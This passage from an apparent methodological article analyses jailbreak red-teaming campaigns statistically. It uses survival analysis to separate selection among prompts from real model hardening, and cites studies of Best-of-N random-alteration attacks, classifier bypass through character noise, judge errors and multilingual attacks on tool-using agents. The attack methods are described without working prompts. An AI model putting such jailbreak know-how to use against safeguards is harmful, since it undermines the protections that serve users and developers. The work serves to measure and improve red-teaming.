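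The developer gains more when the variants differ more. Fine-tuned versions of one model may share most of their weaknesses. If their p values follow a Beta distribution with α = 5 and β = 45, the average is still 10% but the spread is much narrower, so ten failed attempts lower the expected p only to 8.3%, and the survivor was mostly lucky. The estimate also holds only for the attacks in the set. Real users may try others, which the surviving variant may not resist.

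### Where the comparison with mortality strains

Unlike death, a jailbreak is neither permanent nor certain. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a prompt that had already broken its target and then worked on only 5 of 10 further attempts. "Broken" records a single event, and a broken prompt with p = 0.05 may well look safe on the next attempt. This is another reason to keep attacking items after they break, since a single success is weak evidence of how vulnerable an item is.

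Attackers also learn from breaks. The earlier comparison between learning and ageing does not capture this, because a person does not age faster when a neighbour dies. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that carries lessons between attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for others. In both cases, breaking one item can make the remaining items more vulnerable, which counteracts the effect of selection.

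It also makes breaks arrive in clusters. If a team discovers one technique and breaks 15 prompts with it in an afternoon, those 15 successes are closer to one observation than to fifteen, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. A quiet week afterwards may only be the gap before the team's next discovery.

However, some attackers learn more than others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker rewrote harmful requests to get past a monitor. Several adaptive steps, each building on the last, worked no better than repeating the first step. A fixed p for each item is a reasonable assumption for an attacker like that, but usually not for a skilled human team.

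### Repeated attempts that are not new attempts

A hundred attempts on an item give more information than one only if their results can differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks sent exactly the same text every time to a model running at temperature 0 (a setting that always picks the likeliest next word) with a fixed random seed, so the responses varied only through small side effects of how the server grouped requests. Reading the responses would not have exposed the fault, because each one was genuine. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

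Duplicate attempts look like very strong selection because the hazard collapses after the first attempt. The survivors have in effect withstood only one attack, but the team concludes that each has withstood a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the responses by dividing the number of distinct responses to each item by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all items. In their repaired main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. An item with only three distinct responses in a hundred attempts would score 0.03. A low score is only a warning, because a safeguard that blocks a request often returns the same canned refusal each time. If a team treated low scores as errors, it would discard the results for its strongest safeguards.

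Repeating a prompt can also give an attacker new chances against only part of a system. Zhang and colleagues tested LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that screens requests before the model receives them. When they sent one fixed text per behaviour 100 times, the classifier passed it every time for 10 of the 100 behaviours and never for 86. A different attack added fresh random character noise to the request each time. The classifier passed only 2.6% of these prompts, compared with 13.2% of the fixed texts, but at least one prompt got through for 53 behaviours instead of 14. Sending 100 copies of a fixed text was therefore close to a single attempt against the classifier, but not against the model behind it, because the model's answers to the requests that passed still varied.

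Temperature 0 does not always make attempts identical either. Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models' output still varied. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 with identical prompts. This average alone does not show that outcomes varied between attempts at the same prompt, because one prompt in eighteen failing every time would produce the same figure, but the study describes the rates as consistent across prompts.

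Lowering the temperature in the middle of a campaign can look like a safety improvement. With no safeguard in place, Zhang and colleagues elicited 96 of 100 behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts at temperature 1, and 83 at temperature 0. With SAGE, a safeguard that has the model assess each request before answering, they elicited 59 at temperature 1 and 16 at temperature 0.

### Judge errors that accumulate

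A judge that is right about nearly every response can be badly wrong about an item. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it marks a failed attempt as a success. If its errors are independent, an item that never breaks still gets at least one false success within K attempts with probability

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with an error rate of 1% and 50 attempts, the probability of at least one error is 39.5%. A team that stops at the first recorded success would therefore remove almost two fifths of its unbreakable prompts.

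These errors tend to hide selection because they keep the measured hazard from falling below a minimum level. In the pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, the hazard should settle near 1%. With f = 1% and no missed successes, the measured hazard settles near 2%, and about half of the late "successes" are false. A red team looking at that curve might think it was still making steady progress.

If the judge's errors are not independent, they can produce a decline that looks like selection. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final responses from the model Vicuna to requests in low-resource languages and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would probably count every such reply as a success. Prompts that tend to produce these replies would be marked as broken early and leave the pool, and the recorded success rate would then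 fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much repetition widens the differences between judges by sending 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. In their main test, which used one response per request, none of the three judges had found a success. Over 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier and 50% by a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal manual review found about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but keyword matching more than doubled the number of requests that appeared to succeed.

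Judging each success several times before removing the item would help. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if ten separate verdicts all found it harmful, which lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, so it came entirely from randomness in the verdicts. A judge at temperature 0 will repeat its mistakes, however, so ten verdicts from it are no better than one. Requiring unanimity also misses real jailbreaks. A judge that correctly flags a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority of verdicts, or a human check of each first success, would miss fewer.

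### When two success rates are comparable

All of these problems bear on when a difference between two success rates is meaningful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat each measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Three choices define that probability: what counts as success, which population the harmful requests come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. They argue that a comparison is meaningful when it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires each ASR to measure its own probability accurately.

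They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be clearly invalid, and jailbreak researchers make similar comparisons. One study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method, counting a request as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, and 31% for a rival method with only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

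Reading a falling hazard as a change in the model fails the same condition, because the first-round rate describes the original pool of prompts and the tenth-round rate describes only the prompts that had not yet been broken. The comparison is good evidence about how fast the remaining prompts break. To learn whether the model changed, the team has to compare rates on the same population of prompts with the same number of attempts.

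Measurement validity can fail even when everything else matches, because a judge may make different errors on different models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, an error that was rare with other models. If a repair between rounds changes how a model refuses, the judge's error rate and the ASR may change too.

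Small samples add a third problem, but larger samples would not fix the first two. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the attack success rate. Many apparent declines between rounds would fit within that range.

Many of these differences occur together in the MLCommons benchmark. Its main measure is the increase in a system's unsafe-response rate when testers add an attack to the prompts. The average increase was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. In version 1.0, the three smaller systems had an average increase of about 21 points, so the average for the five large ones was roughly zero. The choice of systems could therefore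 account for much of the drop.

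## What repeated attacks on unchanged models show

Hardening cannot explain a falling success rate if nobody changes the model, so experiments that send the same requests to the same model many times come closest to showing selection on its own. They also give some idea of how widely prompts differ in vulnerability and whether a prompt that resists one attack tends to resist the next.

### Sixty prompts and ten identical attempts

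Topol tested three small open models (Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) on prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The 60 prompts were split evenly among misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each prompt word for word, in a fresh conversation each time, until it succeeded or had failed ten times.

On Phi-3 Mini, 57% of prompts survived five attempts and 48% survived ten. The first five attempts broke 26 prompts, and the next five broke another 5. The average hazard, the chance that an attempt breaks a prompt that has survived so far, fell from about 11% to about 3%.

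The model and the wording stayed the same between attempts, and each fresh conversation included none of the earlier refusals. Each prompt's p should therefore have been the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, which leaves selection and chance as explanations for the decline. Chance alone is unlikely. If all the prompts had been equally vulnerable, the second five attempts should have broken about 15 of the remaining 34, and a gap as large as the one Topol found would arise less than 1% of the time.

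The results by category show the mix of survivors changing.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unbroken at start | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| General harm | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| All prompts | 60 | 34 | 29 |

Misinformation prompts made up a third of the pool at the start but only 15% of the survivors after five attempts. This shift explains only part of the decline. If prompts had differed only by category, the second five attempts should still have broken 11 or 12 of them. Only 5 broke, so prompts within a category probably differed a good deal too.

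If each prompt's vulnerability stays constant and vulnerabilities across prompts follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, survival is 0.56 after five attempts and 0.49 after ten. Two parameters can match almost any two numbers, so this fit shows only that constant vulnerabilities are enough to produce the decline. The fit also matches Topol's median time to jailbreak for Phi-3 Mini, which is two attempts. In the fitted mixture, 15 prompts break on the first attempt and 5 more on the second, so the median for the 31 that broke would be the second attempt.

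That median covers only the prompts that broke. Topol also lists a median of two attempts for Llama 3.2, even though 54 of the 60 prompts never broke.

Topol instead attributes the early breaks to a "vulnerability window" over roughly the first six attempts, in which safeguards weaken, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the context during it. But every attempt already began in a fresh conversation, so the early breaks happened despite context resets. The hazard was also highest near the start, before repeated pressure could have worn the safeguards down.

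The two readings lead to different advice. Topol suggests that a model with a high success rate but a rapidly falling hazard, such as Phi-3 Mini, may suit brief, monitored interactions. If selection caused the fall, brief interactions suit such a model badly, because they consist mostly of first attempts, where the hazard under the mixture is 25%. The lower hazard later on applies to prompts that have already failed several times, and a new user's request has not.

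Topol also suggests making the model stricter as failed attempts accumulate. This could still help against persistent attackers, but it would come too late for most of the weak prompts. In the fitted mixture, about half of the breaks happen on the first attempt.

Some of the hazard estimates rest on few breaks, with only 5 behind the later hazard on Phi-3 Mini. Topol describes the hazard for the other two models as largely constant, but Llama 3.2 had 5 breaks in the first five attempts and 1 in the next five, while Qwen3 had 2 in each period. These counts are too small to tell a constant hazard from a steeply falling one.

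The judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of the test cases and gave an inconclusive grade in another 6.4%. If its errors were concentrated on certain prompts, they could also account for part of the fall in the hazard.

### From ten attempts to ten thousand

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer series of attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent a model randomly altered copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests until one succeeded or they had made 10,000 attempts. An automated grader scored the replies, and the team reviewed by hand every reply it flagged. Newer models have replaced the 2024 models they tested, but few other data sets follow individual requests for so long.

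A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With altered copies, the share of requests that succeeded at least once (ASR@N) reached 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The published ASR@N figures imply that the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a request that has not yet succeeded, fell sharply even as the share rose.

| Attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ASR@N at the end | Average hazard | Gemini 1.5 Pro: ASR@N at the end | Average hazard |
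|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 33.5% | 0.81% | 7.7% | 0.16% |
| 51–100 | 41.2% | 0.24% | 11.1% | 0.075% |
| 101–250 | 50.0% | 0.11% | 17.9% | 0.052% |
| 251–500 | 56.6% | 0.057% | 23.5% | 0.028% |
| 501–1,000 | 62.7% | 0.030% | 29.6% | 0.017% |
| 1,001–7,200 | 76.7% | 0.0076% | 47.7% | 0.0048% |

The hazard fell about a hundredfold on Claude and more than thirtyfold on Gemini, although neither model changed. Claude's hazard was five times Gemini's over the first 50 attempts but only 1.6 times Gemini's after the first thousand, because more of Claude's weak requests had dropped out by then.

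These figures probably overstate the decline somewhat. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success on each request, so the success was usually the last attempt recorded. They then shuffled the order of the attempts to smooth the curves, which tends to move the success earlier. This makes the early hazard too high and the late hazard too low, but it probably explains at most a small part of a hundredfold fall.

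*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reanalyses these data. For one request with a fixed p, the chance of staying unbroken through k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, meaning that every further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The pooled results for most models instead follow a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

Once most of the pool has broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. In a power law, that share shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles, so progress slows. The fitted b is 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so halving the left side takes about nine times as many attempts. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, with b at 0.26, it takes about fifteen times as many.

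The pooled curve slows down because the requests differ in p. After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have broken but few with p well below it have, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that, under mild conditions, a pool follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For the Beta distribution used earlier, b is α. When b is below 1, as it is for all the models fitted here, the density keeps rising as p approaches zero, so the pool contains many requests that are extremely hard to break. Even the most vulnerable request under this attack often had a p of only about 0.01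 or 0.1.

The reanalysis also reports that each request's curve is exponential, as the formula predicts. This is weak evidence that p stayed constant, because the method for drawing each curve uses only the number of attempts and successes, and ignores their order. It would draw almost the same curve if a request had become steadily easier or harder to break. The attack's design is better evidence, because each altered copy was drawn at random without using the results of earlier ones. An appendix notes that calling the attempts independent is "not fully correct", because the original team stopped at the first success and sent attempts in batches of 60, but it treats the difference as a minor correction.

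Llama 3 8B was the one model that did not follow the power law. Attack success on it rose much faster, which the reanalysis explains by the absence of very hard requests. The attack was recorded as succeeding on every request within the budget, so there was no group with p near zero to slow the rise of the pooled curve. The same attack on the same requests gave a different curve when the distribution of p was different. However, the reanalysis's explanation depends partly on the grader. Hughes and colleagues give a final figure of 94% for this model because manual review overturned some of the recorded successes. The attack had stopped at those false successes, so nobody knows whether or when it would have succeeded on the affected requests.

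### How much the spread varies between models

Stopping at the first success gives a poor estimate of any one prompt's p. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, avoided this by continuing to sample after successes. In the main experiments, Biroli randomly altered each of up to 400 prompts per model 100 times and sampled 300 replies to each altered version. Prompts that never produced a success stayed in the analysis as censored observations.

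Prompts varied in vulnerability much more on some of the five models than on others. On Qwen2.5-3B, the typical prompt had a p of about 4.6%, and a prompt one standard deviation easier than typical was three times as vulnerable as one a standard deviation harder. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical p was similar, at about 6.4%, but the easier prompt was about 44 times as vulnerable as the harder one.

This difference has a large effect on selection. With Biroli's fitted values, losing half the pool would lower the hazard by about a fifth on Qwen2.5-3B and by about four fifths on Llama-3.1-8B. A team therefore cannot reuse another model's correction for selection, even if the two models have similar initial success rates. The typical p is not a measure of the models' relative safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations for each model.

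Biroli also disputes the power law, arguing that p follows a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law requires. The exponent therefore rises slowly as attempts accumulate. The two curves look alike over the range that most teams test, so the difference matters mainly for predicting success over many more attempts.

Part of the spread comes from how people design benchmarks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* conjectures that designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard, and that researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. Both would make strong selection more common in published studies than in a red team's own list of requests, which might be more uniform in difficulty.

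### Whether a prompt's weakness lasts

Selection also requires that requests that are easy to break now stay easy to break on later attempts. To test this, Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to break, with unbroken requests tied for last, and compared the rankings from separate runs. Two comparisons between runs on GPT-4o mini gave rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 would mean identical order.

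Those figures are about as high as they could be. The number of attempts until a first success varies by chance even when p is fixed, and its natural logarithm has a variance of about 1.6. Hughes and colleagues found that these numbers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they cover four powers of ten, the total variance is about 7.1, which leaves 5.5 for real differences between requests. Two runs would then correlate at about 5.5/7.1, or 0.77, even if every request's p stayed the same.

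The rankings were also similar between different models, with most correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was hard to break on one model was usually hard on others. If a team moves its unbroken requests from one model to another, it therefore starts with a pool that is harder than average, and a low success rate on the new model may partly reflect that. Circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful output from inside the model, seem to have changed which requests were hard, since correlations for a model that used them were only 0.3 to 0.5.

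Some of this agreement may come from the scoring. All the runs used the same grader and the same rules, including one that rejected replies of 50 words or fewer. A request that tends to get a short answer would look hard on every model.

An attack text that succeeds once often fails when it is sent to the same model again. Hughes and colleagues re-sent successful texts 100 times each at temperature 1. On average, the texts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a team saved its successful texts and tried them on the same model a week later, its success rate would fall from 100% to about one of these figures, even if nobody had changed the model. The rate would fall because the team had kept only texts that succeeded once, and some of those successes were lucky.

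### Different attacks break different prompts

The comparisons between models all used one attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) instead varied the attack and recorded which of 100 HarmBench prompts each version succeeded on. One of their two attacks has three alternative ways of framing a request. The other has settings for how heavily it disguises the request and how many examples it gives.

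The paper reports union coverage, the share of prompts broken by at least one version. On Mistral-7B, the three framings broke 19%, 17% and 24% of prompts in a single round. If a prompt's resistance to one framing had no bearing on its resistance to the others, 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 51% of prompts would survive all three, and at least one would break the other 49%. The actual union coverage was 48%.

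| Model and versions combined | Best single version | At least one version | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, three framings, one round | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, three framings, three rounds | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three framings, one round | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six numbers of examples, same disguise | 17% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two levels of disguise | 31% | 43% | 42% |

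If each prompt had been equally vulnerable under all three framings, and vulnerability had varied between prompts as much as in the Beta fit to Phi-3 Mini, only about 31% of prompts would have broken in the first row. Knowing that a prompt had survived one framing was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would survive the next. The covariance between p₁ and p₂ in the earlier formula for the second attempt was close to zero.

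In the Llama-3.1-8B rows, versions that differed only in the number of examples tended to break the same prompts, so together they broke 31% instead of the expected 49%. In the last row, each level of disguise counts as one version, combining all six example counts. The two levels broke 16% and 31% of prompts and had 4 prompts in common, compared with about 5 expected by chance, so prompts broken at one level were no more likely than others to be broken at the other.

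Luck may account for part of this. Maple and colleagues ran each combination of framing and number of rounds only once. A second run with the same framing might also have broken different prompts, in which case the framings would not need to exploit different weaknesses. Either explanation would have the same result for selection. When the team switches to another version of the attack, the surviving prompts are almost as easy to break as fresh ones.

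Prompts may still have some general weakness. Hughes and colleagues found moderate correlations between attacks through text, images and audio, which differ more than three framings do. A single success or failure is also a much cruder measure of difficulty than the number of attempts needed. Together, the two studies suggest that a prompt's frailty depends on the attack, and is more similar across some attacks than others. A campaign's hazard may therefore fall while the team repeats one technique and jump when it finds another.

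### When each attempt is a new strategy

Talokar and colleagues tested this more realistic kind of campaign on tool-using AI agents. A planning model wrote up to ten strategies for each request. An attacking model then tried them one at a time, adjusting to the target's replies, until it had completed every step of one strategy. The 176 requests covered 44 harmful behaviours, each worded in four ways.

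Most of the gain came from the first five strategies. The team scored how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, keeping the best result for each request. On Qwen3-Next, the average score was 67.8% with a budget of five strategies and 72.7% with ten. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 29.7% and 34.1%. These scores measure partial completion, so they cannot be converted into hazards, but they suggest that later strategies achieved less against the requests that remained.

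Selection is a less certain explanation here than for Topol's identical attempts, because the planning model may have offered its best strategies first. The attacker also may not have learned from one strategy to the next, since the team reused the same English plans in every language. The team would have to try the strategies in random order to tell whether the later strategies were weaker or the remaining pool was harder.

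Talokar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an attack's language affects how quickly it succeeds, and selection can bias that comparison too. Suppose half the behaviours have a hazard of 40% per strategy in English and the other half 4%, and that switching to a second language halves both. The pooled hazard on the first strategy is 22% in English and 11% in the second language, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. By the sixth strategy, most of the easy behaviours have broken in English, but many remain unbroken in the second language. The pooled hazards are then 7.1% and 6.8%, so the second language seems to offer almost no protection.

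To avoid this, the team used a stratified Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis. For behaviour i and strategy number s, it writes the hazard as

$$h_i(s \mid x) = h_{0,i}(s)\, e^{\beta x},$$

where x indicates the language and h₀,ᵢ(s) is the hazard for that behaviour in English. Each behaviour has its own baseline, which can take any shape as s increases. The model estimates β only by comparing languages within the same behaviour, at the same strategy number, among attacks that have not yet succeeded. The hazard ratio e^β is then the effect of the language, with differences in difficulty between behaviours removed. In the invented example it would be 0.5 for the first strategy and for the sixth.

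Attacks on Qwen3-Next succeeded more slowly in Telugu than in English (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.44 to 0.74), while attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded faster in Urdu than in English (1.18 to 2.08). On GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English. Five of the 18 intervals excluded a ratio of 1, when chance alone would produce about one such interval. Judge errors are less of a worry than in Topol's experiment, because human reviewers found that the judge of completed steps was right in 99% of the cases it marked as complete and caught 94% of the real completions.

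Stratifying by behaviour does not remove differences between wordings of the same behaviour. For example, half of the wordings named the tools the agent should use and half did not. If some wordings are easier to break, those will still drop out first, and the estimated effect of language will be somewhat too close to 1.

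## Testing for selection against real improvement

In the earlier pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, the hazard falls from 6.8% on the first attempt to 5.4%, then 4.2%, and eventually about 1%, even though no prompt's p changes. In a hypothetical second pool of the same size, all the prompts are alike, but the developer tightens the model's safeguards a little after every attempt, so that each prompt's p falls through the same series of values. If a team stops testing each prompt after its first success, the expected number of breaks on any given attempt is the same for both pools. Testing 100,000 prompts instead of 100 would measure the shared hazard curve more precisely, but it would not help the team tell the two pools apart.

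A uniform pool with a falling p can produce any falling hazard in this way, so a decline alone is never evidence for selection over hardening. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* infers from its front-loaded successes that "each model's deeper refusal behaviour is stable". That may be true, but the successes would also come early if refusals grew stronger at each step.

### Signs of selection that mislead

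The shape of a decline in attack success is an unreliable test for selection, although in the simplest examples selection produces a decline that is steep at first and then levels off. Many demographers took a similar pattern, the slowing rise of death rates in old age, as a sign that frail people had already died. *Mortality Deceleration and Mortality Selection* (Wrigley-Field, 2014) showed that this sign is unreliable even in a population with only two groups. The slowdown can begin while most people are still frail, it can happen twice, and selection can speed up the rise in death rates as well as slow it.

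Selection speeds up before it fades if most of the population starts out frail. The dissertation *What Death Reveals about Life* (Wrigley-Field, 2014) follows one simulated generation that is 75% frail at age 50. The acceleration of its death rate begins to weaken at 68, when 66% of the survivors are still frail, and weakens again at 91, when fewer than 1% are. Of 1,151 simulated generations with realistic death rates, a third had two such slowdowns. The standard logistic curve allows only one, and fitting it also falsely indicated a slowdown in every generation that had none.

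Something similar can happen with constant p. In a pool of 90 weak and 10 tough prompts, with the same p values as before (0.3 and 0.01), the hazard drops by 1.0 percentage point between the first and second attempts and by 2.5 points between the seventh and eighth. A developer who had been patching the model during those weeks might conclude from the faster decline that the patches were starting to work.

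### What identification theory adds

Economists met the same problem in studies of unemployment. People who have been out of work for a long time find jobs more slowly, perhaps because unemployment damages their prospects, or perhaps because the most employable people left first. Economists call the real change "true duration dependence" and the effect of selection "spurious duration dependence". They usually write the hazard as a product of three parts:

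$$h(t \mid x, z) = z\,\phi(x)\,\lambda(t).$$

Here z is a person's unobserved frailty, φ(x) is the effect of observed traits such as age or education, and λ(t) is a change over time that scales everyone's risk by the same factor. For a red team, λ(t) would fall if the target model hardened and stay constant if it did not. The identification question is whether unlimited data would be enough to determine λ(t) and the distribution of z separately.

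Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that selection could not be distinguished from real change over time. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that it could, provided that the model includes observed explanatory variables. This works because selection changes the gap between groups. Suppose a red team has two categories of request with the same mix of weak and tough prompts, except that every prompt's probability of success is half as large in the second category.

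| | First category | Second category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, either explanation | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2.0 |
| Attempt 11, selection only | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| Attempt 11, uniform categories and hardening | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.0 |

Under selection, the first category loses its weak prompts sooner, and by attempt 11 the two hazards are almost equal. If the prompts within each category were all alike and the model hardened against both categories in the same proportion, the ratio of the hazards would still be 2. This ratio can therefore distinguish these explanations when the curve for one category cannot.

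The weak point is the phrase "in the same proportion". If the developer's patches did more for the first category, the gap would close even without selection. The model assumes this did not happen, and the data cannot confirm that assumption.

Elbers and Ridder's result also requires average frailty to be finite. Heckman and Taber's survey of this literature, *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, shows why with an example of two populations. In the first, everybody's hazard falls over time and average frailty is finite. In the second, everybody's hazard is constant and average frailty is infinite. In red-team terms, the first is hardening and the second is pure selection, yet both produce the same survival curve at every value of the explanatory variables. Ridder and Woutersen (2002), in *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the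 Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, point out that no data can be used to test whether average frailty is finite. In the published version, Ridder and Woutersen (2003) replace this requirement with one that is easier to judge, namely that λ(t) is neither zero nor infinite near the start of the test.

Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, showed that a researcher can sometimes do without explanatory variables by assuming a formula for λ(t). For instance, if each item's hazard changes in proportion to some power of time and average frailty is finite, a single curve is enough to recover both the power and the distribution of frailty. That assumption suits red-teaming poorly because safeguards tend to change in jumps, when a developer ships a patch. A researcher who fitted a smooth formula would misread the jump and might attribute part of it to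 frailty.

Observing repeated events for each individual allows much weaker assumptions. Heckman and Taber report Honoré's result that two durations per individual are enough to identify the model, without explanatory variables, an assumed formula for λ(t) or a finite average frailty. The two durations may even follow different λ(t), as long as each individual's frailty is the same in both. Demographers can rarely use this result because each person dies only once, but a red team can break a prompt, start again and measure how long the second break takes.

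In the pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, those that broke on the first attempt of one run would break on the first attempt of a second run 26.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the rest. If all prompts were alike, the two groups would break equally often in the second run, even if the model had changed between runs.

A second observation can also show that a model is wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used two observations per individual, in data on jobs and on price changes, to test whether hazards multiply as the formula requires, and rejected that assumption. In red-teaming, the formula's most doubtful assumption is that z is a single number. *Multidimensional Mortality Selection* notes that all the standard demographic models share this assumption, but in the experiments with different framings, prompts that survived one framing were hardly any tougher against the next.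 Both runs should therefore use the same attack.

In practice, two observations per item are also too few. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, simulated data with no frailty but with an explanatory variable whose effect changed over time. In samples of 300 with a strong change, a standard test wrongly found frailty 31% of the time with two events per individual, 15% with five and 10% with ten. They conclude that the rate of false findings is reasonable only with about ten or more observations per individual or group.

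### A rising hazard rules out selection alone

Although a falling hazard settles nothing, a rising one does. If each item has a fixed p and its attempts are independent, it survives t attempts with probability (1 − p)^t. The survival curve is the average of these over the pool:

$$S(t) = E\left[(1-p)^t\right].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives

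$$S(t)^2 \le S(t-1)\,S(t+1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)} \ge \frac{S(t)}{S(t-1)}.$$

Each ratio is the share of survivors that get through one more attempt. This share can never fall, so the hazard can never rise, whatever the distribution of p. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proves the same thing for AI agents that retry a failed task from scratch, and adds that success among the remaining tasks stays level only if they are all equally hard. (Averages of this form obey further restrictions, on how quickly the decline itself can change, but testing those takes far more data than most campaigns produce.)

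Selection alone cannot raise the attack success rate, so a clear rise means that something else happened. Attackers may have found a better technique, or an update may have weakened a safeguard. The accelerating death rates in Wrigley-Field's simulations are consistent with this, because each simulated person's risk rises with age.

The rule applies only to a closed pool in which every surviving item gets one attempt per step. If the team adds new requests in week four, or returns to the targets that looked most promising, the success rate can rise even if no p changes. The rise must also be too large to be plausibly due to chance. Suppose a team breaks 3 of 45 remaining prompts one week and 8 of the remaining 42 the next. The rate has nearly tripled, but if all the survivors had the same constant p, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With 12 breaks in the second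 week, the probability would be below 1%.

When the hazard falls, as it usually does, the team needs a different kind of data. The tests below run from strongest to weakest, starting with the one that depends least on assumptions about frailty.

### Attack every item the same number of times

The most direct test is to keep attacking every item even after it breaks and compare success rates between passes through the pool. This rules out selection. In the pool of 20 weak and 80 tough prompts, the expected number of successes is 6.8 per pass if nothing changes. If a patch halves every p after the fifth pass, the expected total falls from 34 over the first five passes to 17 over the next five. The standard deviation of that difference is about 6, so the team would probably detect the change even with only 100 prompts.

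Continuing after the first success on a prompt adds relatively few attempts when most of the pool is tough. Eleven attempts on each of 100 prompts make 1,100 attempts, while a team that stopped at each first success would make about 900. Stopping saves attempts mostly on weak prompts, and there are only 20 of them.

Complete records can also be used to calculate how much decline selection alone would have produced. Huang reanalysed four recorded runs of a coding agent on each of 500 programming tasks, rearranged each task's runs into every possible order, and stopped each sequence at its first success. On average, 59.7% of tasks were completed within one attempt, 66.1% within two, 68.5% within three and 70.0% within four. The hazards, meaning the success rates among tasks not yet completed, were therefore 59.7%, 15.9%, 7.1% and 4.8%. A change in the agent over time could not have caused this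 fall, because every run appears equally often in every position.

A red team could make the same calculation and then plot first successes in their true order. If the true curve falls faster than the rearranged one, prompts became harder to break during the campaign. If the two curves agree, selection alone could explain the decline. In Huang's figures, completing one more task cost an average of $0.70 on the first attempt, about $3 on the second and about $10 on the fourth.

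The late part of a curve can be misleading even when the records are complete. Biroli made 10,000 altered versions of every prompt in a data set, kept the prompts that never broke, and calculated the survival curve afterwards. Once the budget was large enough, the curve depended on the single hardest prompt in the set, so its hazard stopped falling. This happened sooner in smaller sets. A hazard that levels off may therefore mean only that few prompts are left, and does not show that a period of hardening has ended.

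This test suits automated attackers better than people. A person who has already broken a prompt remembers how, so a second success is weak evidence of how hard the prompt originally was.

### Keep a random reference set

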